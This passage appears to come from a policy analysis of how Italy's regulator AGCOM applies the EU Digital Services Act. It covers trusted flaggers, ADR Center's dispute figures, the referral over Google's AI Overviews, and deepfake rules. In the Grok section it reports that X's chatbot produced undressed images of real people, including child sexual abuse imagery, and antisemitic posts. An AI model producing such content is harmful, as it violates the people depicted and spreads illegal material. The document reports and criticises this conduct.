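AGCOM's approval of AGE was more controversial. AGCOM adopted resolution 255/26/CONS on 3 November 2026 and published it on 25 November, according to Zazoom's *Agcom e Digital Services Act* (2026), which carries the opening of an Il Giornale d'Italia article. The status lasts three years. AGE will work with Setteottobre, an association named after Hamas's 7 October 2023 attack on Israel.

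Press reports differ on who holds trusted flagger status. Adnkronos' *Antisemitismo e odio online, Agcom riconosce AGE con Setteottobre come 'trusted flagger'* (2026) describes AGE as the flagger and Setteottobre as its partner, while Il Fatto Quotidiano's *Agcom* (2026) reports that AGCOM recognised both. This matters because the tests in Article 22 apply to the holder. If AGE alone holds the status, it is responsible for every notice, including those about posts Setteottobre found.

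Critics doubt that the two associations will be objective. An il manifesto article, carried by Zazoom as *L’Agcom arruola segnalatori d’odio affidabili filo Israele* (2026), calls them pro-Israel in its headline and puts the word "reliable" in quotation marks. Zazoom's *Ddl antisemitismo l' algoritmo della censura* (2026) links the approval to Italy's antisemitism bill and warns that the flaggers could obscure debate about Israel. Critics fear that the flaggers will report political criticism as hatred and that platforms will remove it to be safe.

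The case for the approval is good in principle. Recital 61 gives organisations that report illegal racist and xenophobic content as an example of suitable flaggers, and an association of lawyers should know the relevant law. Before AGE, none of the flaggers in the table had a general remit for hate speech. Permesso Negato covers it only in connection with intimate images, and Tutela Digitale asked to cover it but then gave it up. Having a cause cannot be enough to disqualify an applicant, because AGCOM would then have had to turn away the music industry and the children's charities as well.

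Objectivity is harder to secure in flagging antisemitism than in flagging copyright infringement. Whether a site has permission to show a film is usually a question of fact, but people disagree in good faith about where criticism of Israel becomes antisemitism. An organisation with a strong position on Israel may draw that line differently from a court.

Whether the critics' fear is justified depends largely on what AGE reports. A flagger's right to priority covers notices of illegal content, such as incitement to religious hatred. Harsh criticism of a government is not illegal in itself. In 2024, however, AGCOM wrote that flaggers' work did not seem limited to illegal content and could extend to posts that break a platform's own terms. It relied on recital 62, which only says that platforms may choose to use flaggers this way. If platforms use AGE this way, the fear becomes more plausible,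 because a platform's hate-speech rules can be stricter than the law.

AGE's annual reports will provide some evidence. The first to cover a full calendar year is due by the end of January 2028. If platforms reject many of AGE's notices, that would support the critics. A high acceptance rate would be less conclusive, because platforms may also remove lawful posts. Anyone who thinks a platform has wrongly removed a post after a notice from AGE can appeal to the platform or go to an out-of-court dispute body.

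### Certifying a dispute body

Dispute bodies hear cases about removed posts, reduced visibility, suspended accounts and lost advertising income. People who reported content can also use them if the platform decided to leave it up. The service costs users little or nothing, and a platform that loses pays the body's fees. Users can choose any body certified in the EU that handles their kind of dispute, so Italians are not limited to those certified by AGCOM.

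To be certified under Article 21(3), a body must:

- be impartial and independent of both platforms and users, including financially;
- have expertise in the subject of the disputes;
- pay its members in a way that does not depend on the outcome;
- be easy to reach online;
- settle disputes quickly, efficiently and cheaply in at least one official EU language;
- follow clear and fair rules that anyone can consult.

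This independence test is broader than the one for flaggers because it covers both sides of the dispute. AGCOM's procedure is in resolution 282/24/CONS, which took effect on 15 September 2024, the same day as the flagger rules. A certified body must report each year on the disputes it received, their outcomes, the average resolution time and any difficulties.

AGCOM certified its first out-of-court dispute body, ADR Center, in resolution 501/24/CONS, and its report for 2025 mentions no other. ADR Center initially handled disputes in Italian and English. Resolution 107/25/CONS added 14 more languages, including French, German, Polish and Spanish, which opened the service to users in much of the EU.

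### What ADR Center's figures mean

ADR Center handled 2,766 disputes between 18 December 2024 and 31 December 2025. Its caseload grew from fewer than 100 disputes in the first quarter of 2025 to about 1,700 between September and November. In its report, AGCOM attributes the growth to greater awareness among users and the organisations that represent them, though a wave of account suspensions could also have contributed.

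Of the disputes, 1,621 (58.6%) concerned suspended or closed accounts. Meta's services were involved most often, followed by Snapchat, Google's services and the Hinge dating group. More than two-thirds of the cases came from Italy, France, Poland, Germany and Spain.

ADR Center overturned the platform's measure wholly or partly in 83.7% of its decisions and upheld it in 7.6%. AGCOM does not explain the remaining 8.7%. These figures don't show that platforms get most moderation decisions wrong, because people who go to a dispute body are a small group with unusually strong grievances, and AGCOM doesn't say how often the platform replied.

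The missing reply rate could considerably change how these results should be interpreted. If a platform sends no evidence, the body may have little to consider except the user's account. If, for illustration, platforms stayed silent in half of the decisions and lost all of those, they would have lost about 67% of the cases they contested and won about 15%. A 67% loss rate would still be high, but the overall 83.7% would partly reflect platforms' silence rather than bad moderation. ADR Center could clarify this by publishing separate results for cases with and without a reply.

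### When a platform ignores the decision

A user who wins at ADR Center may still not get the account back, because Article 21 gives dispute bodies no power to impose a binding settlement. AGCOM reported many cases where platforms had carried out decisions only partly or not at all. In a survey ADR Center ran at the end of 2025, users gave this as their main source of dissatisfaction.

AGCOM received only 16 complaints from users about ignored decisions, compared with 2,766 disputes. The number probably understates the problem, since users whose favourable decisions were ignored have little reason to start again with a regulator. AGCOM named Meta as the main platform concerned. It said that, for now, the out-of-court process seemed to bring no gain in efficiency and, if anything, to widen the range of complaints.

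AGCOM's report does not give Meta's reasons. The DSA does not require Meta to comply with a decision it has considered and rejected, but it does require platforms to engage with dispute bodies in good faith. A platform that never answers ADR Center is therefore in a weaker legal position than one that sends its evidence, loses and explains why it disagrees. Users who complain to AGCOM would do better to document the platform's silence than to rely only on the decision against it.

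National coordinators began work in 2025 on recommendations for how platforms and dispute bodies should deal with each other, including how decisions should be carried out. AGCOM is also considering whether the system needs some means of enforcement, which would require the EU to change the law. A user whose platform ignores a decision can still go to court, but Article 21 was partly meant to spare users that expense.

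## Working with the European Commission on very large platforms and generative AI

Only the Commission can decide whether Google, Meta or X has done enough about systemic risks. AGCOM can influence those decisions through its seat on the European Board for Digital Services, its election work, its checks of researchers' requests for data, and formal referrals under Article 65(2) of the DSA. It made a referral in April 2026 over the AI summaries in Google Search.

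### A seat on the Board

Each country's coordinator has one vote on the Board, and the Commission chairs the meetings without voting. The Board advises the Commission but cannot give orders to a platform. AGCOM attended all nine Board meetings in 2025. That year the Board contributed to the Commission's cases against X, TikTok, AliExpress and Temu, but AGCOM doesn't say what its own part in them was.

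Eight working groups do the detailed work on legal questions, cooperation between authorities, content moderation and data access, the integrity of information, consumers and marketplaces, minors, orders and crime, and IT. AGCOM is vice-chair of the legal group.

The Board also supported converting two voluntary codes, on disinformation and hate speech, into codes of conduct under Article 45 of the DSA. Companies still choose whether to sign the new codes, so AGCOM overstates their force when it calls them binding. However, a very large service that signs must let independent auditors check whether it keeps its commitments.

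### Elections and researchers' data

In 2025 the Board updated its Election Toolkit, a set of good practices for authorities that deal with online risks to elections. AGCOM helped draft and apply it. If a fake recording of a candidate spreads on a large social network just before a vote, AGCOM can alert the platform and the Commission.

AGCOM also regulates Italian media, so it has pressed for closer coordination between the Board and the EU's board of media regulators. AGCOM's report for 2025 describes no intervention in a particular Italian election. Formal cooperation with other Italian institutions on election risks was still only planned.

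Article 40 gives approved researchers access to unpublished data from very large services for research on systemic risks or the measures against them. An Italian researcher can apply to AGCOM, which makes an initial assessment and sends it to the coordinator of the country where the service is established. That coordinator must take AGCOM's view into account but makes the final decision.

AGCOM received no such requests in 2025, but the detailed EU rules took effect only on 29 October, so that year's total is a poor measure of demand. AGCOM had taken part in a trial of the procedure and set up a web page and a contact point for applicants.

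### How a referral works

Under Article 65(2), a coordinator can ask the Commission to assess a suspected breach by a very large service, even one established in another country. For the extra duties of very large services, such as those on systemic risk, the coordinator needs only a reason to suspect a breach. For any other DSA duty, it must suspect a systematic breach that seriously affects users in its own country.

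Under Article 65(3), the referral must give the provider's contact point, the relevant facts, the provisions at issue and the coordinator's reasons for suspecting a breach, including the facts that show it is systemic. The coordinator can add any other information it considers relevant.

The Commission does not have to open a case. Article 65 sets no deadline for its answer, whereas a coordinator has two months to answer a request from another coordinator.

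If the Commission opens proceedings, the coordinator of establishment loses its power to enforce the DSA over the same suspected breach. In a case against Google, that would be the Irish coordinator. AGCOM does not have this power over Google, but it would have to send the Commission any relevant information it held. National authorities would keep their powers under other laws, such as copyright law.

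### The publishers' complaint about Google

FIEG, the Italian federation of newspaper publishers, complained to AGCOM on 16 October 2025 about AI Overviews, the AI-written text that Google shows above its search results. The resolution that followed, AGCOM's *Delibera n. 104/26/CONS* (2026), also covers AI Mode, a newer conversational form of search.

To produce an overview, Google searches its web index and database of facts for relevant material, and its Gemini language model turns this into a short answer with links to sources. FIEG says Google introduced the feature in Italy in March 2025.

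FIEG argued that a search engine should send readers to the sites that produce information, not replace them. It complained that the summaries reduced the variety of sources and cost publishers income. It also said that they could contain invented information which users couldn't easily check, and that Google didn't make clear how it chose its sources. FIEG objected that publishers had no practical way to refuse, because trying to keep their articles out of the summaries risked removing them from ordinary search results as well.

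On 26 November AGCOM sent Google questions on five subjects:

- the terms of use;
- how Google collects data, profiles users and trains its systems;
- how it writes answers and ranks sources;
- its relations with publishers;
- how it checks the answers.

Google replied in January 2026 that AGCOM had no legal basis for demanding this information, but it answered "in a spirit of sincere cooperation and good faith". AGCOM then held hearings with Google, FIEG and FISC, the federation of Italian Catholic weeklies. The two federations later sent AGCOM traffic data.

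AGCOM's Council decided on 29 April 2026 that Google's explanations had not removed its concerns, especially about media pluralism. It asked the Commission to assess AI Overviews and AI Mode under Articles 27, 34 and 35 of the DSA. The Commission could assess the matter and decide not to open an investigation, although *Italy's media regulator asks EU to investigate Google AI search tools* (Pollina, 2026) described AGCOM's request as one for an investigation.

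### Did AGCOM have the power to ask?

Google was probably right that it did not have to answer. AGCOM based its questions on Article 65(3)(c), which allows a referral to include information the coordinator has gathered on its own initiative. That wording implies a coordinator may look for information, but doesn't require a company to provide any. Article 65(1) gives the investigative powers to the Commission, and AGCOM's own powers under Article 51 do not extend to Google Ireland.

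The objection does not undermine the referral, however. AGCOM needed a reason to suspect a breach, and the publishers' evidence alone could have provided one. If Google had refused to answer, the Commission could have asked the same questions and fined it for any false answers.

The inclusion of Article 27 is easier to attack. This article requires online platforms to explain how their recommender systems choose what to show, but the DSA defines search engines separately from platforms, so Google could argue that Article 27 doesn't apply to Search. AGCOM's best reply would be Article 38, which requires very large search engines to offer an option without profiling "in addition to" the requirements of Article 27. That phrase suggests the drafters thought Article 27 covered search engines too. AGCOM mentioned Article 38 in its account of the complaint but left it out of the final request.

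### Can AI summaries threaten media pluralism?

Articles 34 and 35 provide the stronger basis for a case against Google's AI summaries. Article 34 requires Google to assess how Search could harm fundamental rights, including the freedom and pluralism of the media, and Article 35 requires it to reduce the risks it finds. The argument is that readers who get an answer from Google have less reason to visit a news site. The site then earns less from advertising, and some publishers may eventually cut their reporting or close.

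Smaller publishers are likely to suffer most if they depend more on search. Suppose summaries cut clicks from search by 30%. A local paper that gets 60% of its visits from search would lose 18% of its visits, while a national paper that gets 20% from search would lose 6%. AGCOM added that Google's system might leave small publishers, and the minority views they carry, out of its summaries.

AGCOM was also concerned that Google provides the summaries as part of ordinary search, without asking users to opt in or accept separate terms, so people may rely on them without thinking about where the information comes from.

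The traffic evidence supports the first step better than the later ones. AGCOM concluded from the federations' data that AI summaries make people significantly less likely to visit the original sites, but the main text of its resolution gives no figures, and the federations have a financial interest in the outcome. FIEG also pointed to a marked fall in clicks in the United States and the United Kingdom. None of this evidence shows how many Italian publishers would have to cut their reporting, or how much of the lost traffic other sources could replace.

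Google answered that AI Overviews and AI Mode are features of Search, not separate services. It said they use the existing ranking systems, appear only for some searches, include links that help people find sites they would otherwise have missed, and still send publishers valuable traffic. It also mentioned a pilot programme of commercial partnerships with news publishers, begun in December 2025, and said both people and automated systems check the quality of answers.

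If visitors who click through from a summary are more interested than ordinary visitors, publishers could lose a smaller share of their income than of their visitors. Google presumably has the data to test this. The Commission can demand those data, and an approved researcher could also request them under Article 40.

Google describes the summaries as part of Search, which may help AGCOM. Search is a designated very large search engine, so Google cannot easily argue that its risk assessment can leave the summaries out. It can still argue that it assessed the risk properly or that its links are a sufficient remedy.

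Payment for journalism is a weaker ground for a DSA case because the DSA does not give publishers a right to be paid. In its annual report to Parliament in July 2026, AGCOM linked the use of articles without adequate consent or payment to the risk to pluralism, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reported. The Commission could require Google to reduce a risk, perhaps by making links more prominent, but compensation is mainly a matter for copyright law or negotiation.

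### The vote and the Commission's response

Commissioner Elisa Giomi, who had also opposed the Cloudflare fine, voted against AGCOM's decision, according to Biondi (2026) in *Google, Agcom takes AI search to the EU Commission*. Biondi gives no reasons for her vote, and the resolution doesn't record it.

AGCOM's president, Giacomo Lasorella, had said in February that the authority was about to make the referral and called the matter "a clear case of impact on information". So the outcome was probably fairly settled before the Council voted. Germany's coordinator, the Bundesnetzagentur, had already sent the Commission a similar request after complaints from German press and media associations.

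The Commission had apparently not opened proceedings on either referral by early December 2026. In July it fined Google €890 million in a decision that also concerned Search. Salerno (2026) reported in *Digital Markets Act, multa Ue a Google da 890 milioni* that the case was about Google favouring its own services and restricting app developers. The decision was made under the Digital Markets Act, a separate law on the market power of large digital companies, and was not a response to AGCOM.

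Engage's *Google aggiorna AI Overviews e AI Mode* (2026) describes Google's new carousels and more visible links to websites. These changes could strengthen Google's defence under Article 35 if they bring readers back to publishers, but more visible links don't necessarily produce more clicks.

AGCOM also set up a permanent roundtable for publishers, Google and other platforms to discuss copyright, AI and fair payment. It scheduled the first meeting for 15 July. Participation is voluntary, and AGCOM acknowledged that most of the issues fall under EU authority.

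### How a deepfake becomes a DSA matter

A deepfake is a generated or altered image, video or recording that falsely appears genuine. The DSA doesn't ban deepfakes, but a deepfake can fall under it as illegal content or as part of a systemic risk.

Laws other than the DSA determine whether a deepfake is illegal. Italy's AI law, Law 132 of 2025, made it a crime to harm someone unjustly by spreading AI-altered images, videos or voices of them without their consent, if these could deceive people into thinking they are genuine. An obvious fake may fall outside this crime but could still break defamation or privacy law, for example. Anyone can report a deepfake they believe is illegal to the platform, and reports from trusted flaggers get priority.

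The systemic-risk rules apply to the service as a whole, so the Commission can investigate whether a very large platform made abusive deepfakes too easy to create or spread, without ruling on each image.

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and the people who use them, and it has its own rules on deepfakes:

| Situation | Applicable rules | Who enforces them |
|---|---|---|
| A user posts an illegal deepfake and the platform ignores reports | DSA duties on notices | The coordinator of establishment, or the Commission for a very large platform |
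| A very large service does too little about deepfakes in general | DSA Articles 34 and 35 | The Commission |
| A company offers an app that makes fake nude images of real people | AI Act ban | National AI authorities or the Commission's AI Office |
| Someone publishes a deepfake without disclosing that AI made it | AI Act Article 50 | Mainly national AI authorities |

The AI Act and the DSA both cover deepfake labels. The AI Act requires AI providers to mark synthetic content in a way software can detect, and generally requires anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake to disclose it. Article 35 of the DSA lists clear labels on deepfakes as one way for a very large service to reduce systemic risks. A missing label can therefore breach the AI Act even if the platform has complied with the DSA.

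Law 132 gives most supervision of the AI Act in Italy to the national cybersecurity agency (ACN) and the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID). AGCOM keeps its powers as Digital Services Coordinator, but the law does not give it general authority over AI systems.

### The Grok case

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X asked its AI chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of sexual images of children that Grok produced at 23,000 or more.

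The European Commission asked X about Grok in September 2025, partly because the chatbot had produced antisemitic posts. In January 2026 it ordered X to keep its internal data on Grok, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission requires X to keep all data on its artificial intelligence*. It opened a formal case on 26 January and announced it in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

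The case concerns whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform, including illegal images, gender-based violence and harm to users' health. The Commission is also examining whether X should have sent it a special risk report before adding those functions. On the same day, it extended an older investigation into how X recommends posts.

Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published assessed Grok. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that the chatbot is either part of X or a related system, and that X had to assess it in both cases. The argument is persuasive because Article 34 expressly covers systems related to a service, but the Commission had not reached a decision by early December 2026.

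There is no record of AGCOM taking separate action on Grok. AGCOM's report for 2025 doesn't mention the chatbot, and the Commission made its announcement without referring to AGCOM. An Italian whose photograph Grok altered can complain to AGCOM, which can forward the complaint to Ireland, where X has its EU base.

### Nudification apps and scam advertisements

The AI Act's ban on AI systems that create sexual deepfakes without consent took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers "nudification" apps, which make a clothed person in a photograph appear naked, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

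The same day, the Commission used the DSA to request information from Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission asked whether they had assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence and what they were doing to stop people from finding and downloading these apps.

The Commission had already asked both app stores about nudification apps in an earlier request on the protection of minors. It may have sent the new request because it was dissatisfied with their response, although it hasn't said so. An information request does not mean that the Commission has found a breach or opened formal proceedings. The Commission does not mention any role for AGCOM.

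The need for a separate ban was disputed. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had earlier argued that existing laws, starting with the DSA, already offered some protection, according to Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*. The ban fills a gap, because the DSA applies to services that carry content or help people find it, and a standalone app that only generates images may not be such a service. But the ban won't make app stores or social networks safer unless the Commission also enforces the DSA against them.

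National coordinators can contribute to Commission cases such as the one against Meta. On 3 December the Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta had done too little about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Some of these advertisements used AI-generated content to impersonate public figures and suggest they had profited from an investment. Meta can still defend itself, and the Commission will consult the Board before any final decision.

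The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) cites complaints from the Irish, Czech and Austrian coordinators, but none from AGCOM. Italian authorities knew about the problem, since Consob had written to Meta about investment scams and told AGCOM. However, AGCOM's report for 2025 mentions no referral on the subject.

### Deepfakes on small sites

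Much of the harm from sexual deepfakes occurs outside the very large platforms. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to sexual deepfakes, and concluded that most of the material was on small sites, often outside the EU.

The figure of 50 includes people named on pages where the images might have been removed or never existed. The researchers found manipulated sexual images still online for eight members, all women. Eight is a better measure of how many had such images online at the time, although a page that advertises fake nudes of a politician can also do harm.

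The systemic-risk rules do not apply to these small sites, but they apply to a very large search engine that leads people to them. AGCOM may have more authority over some of the sites than over X or Google, because it can act against a non-EU host with no legal representative in the EU. It could order such a host to provide a working system for reporting illegal images and fine it for refusing, although it might struggle to identify the owner or collect the fine.
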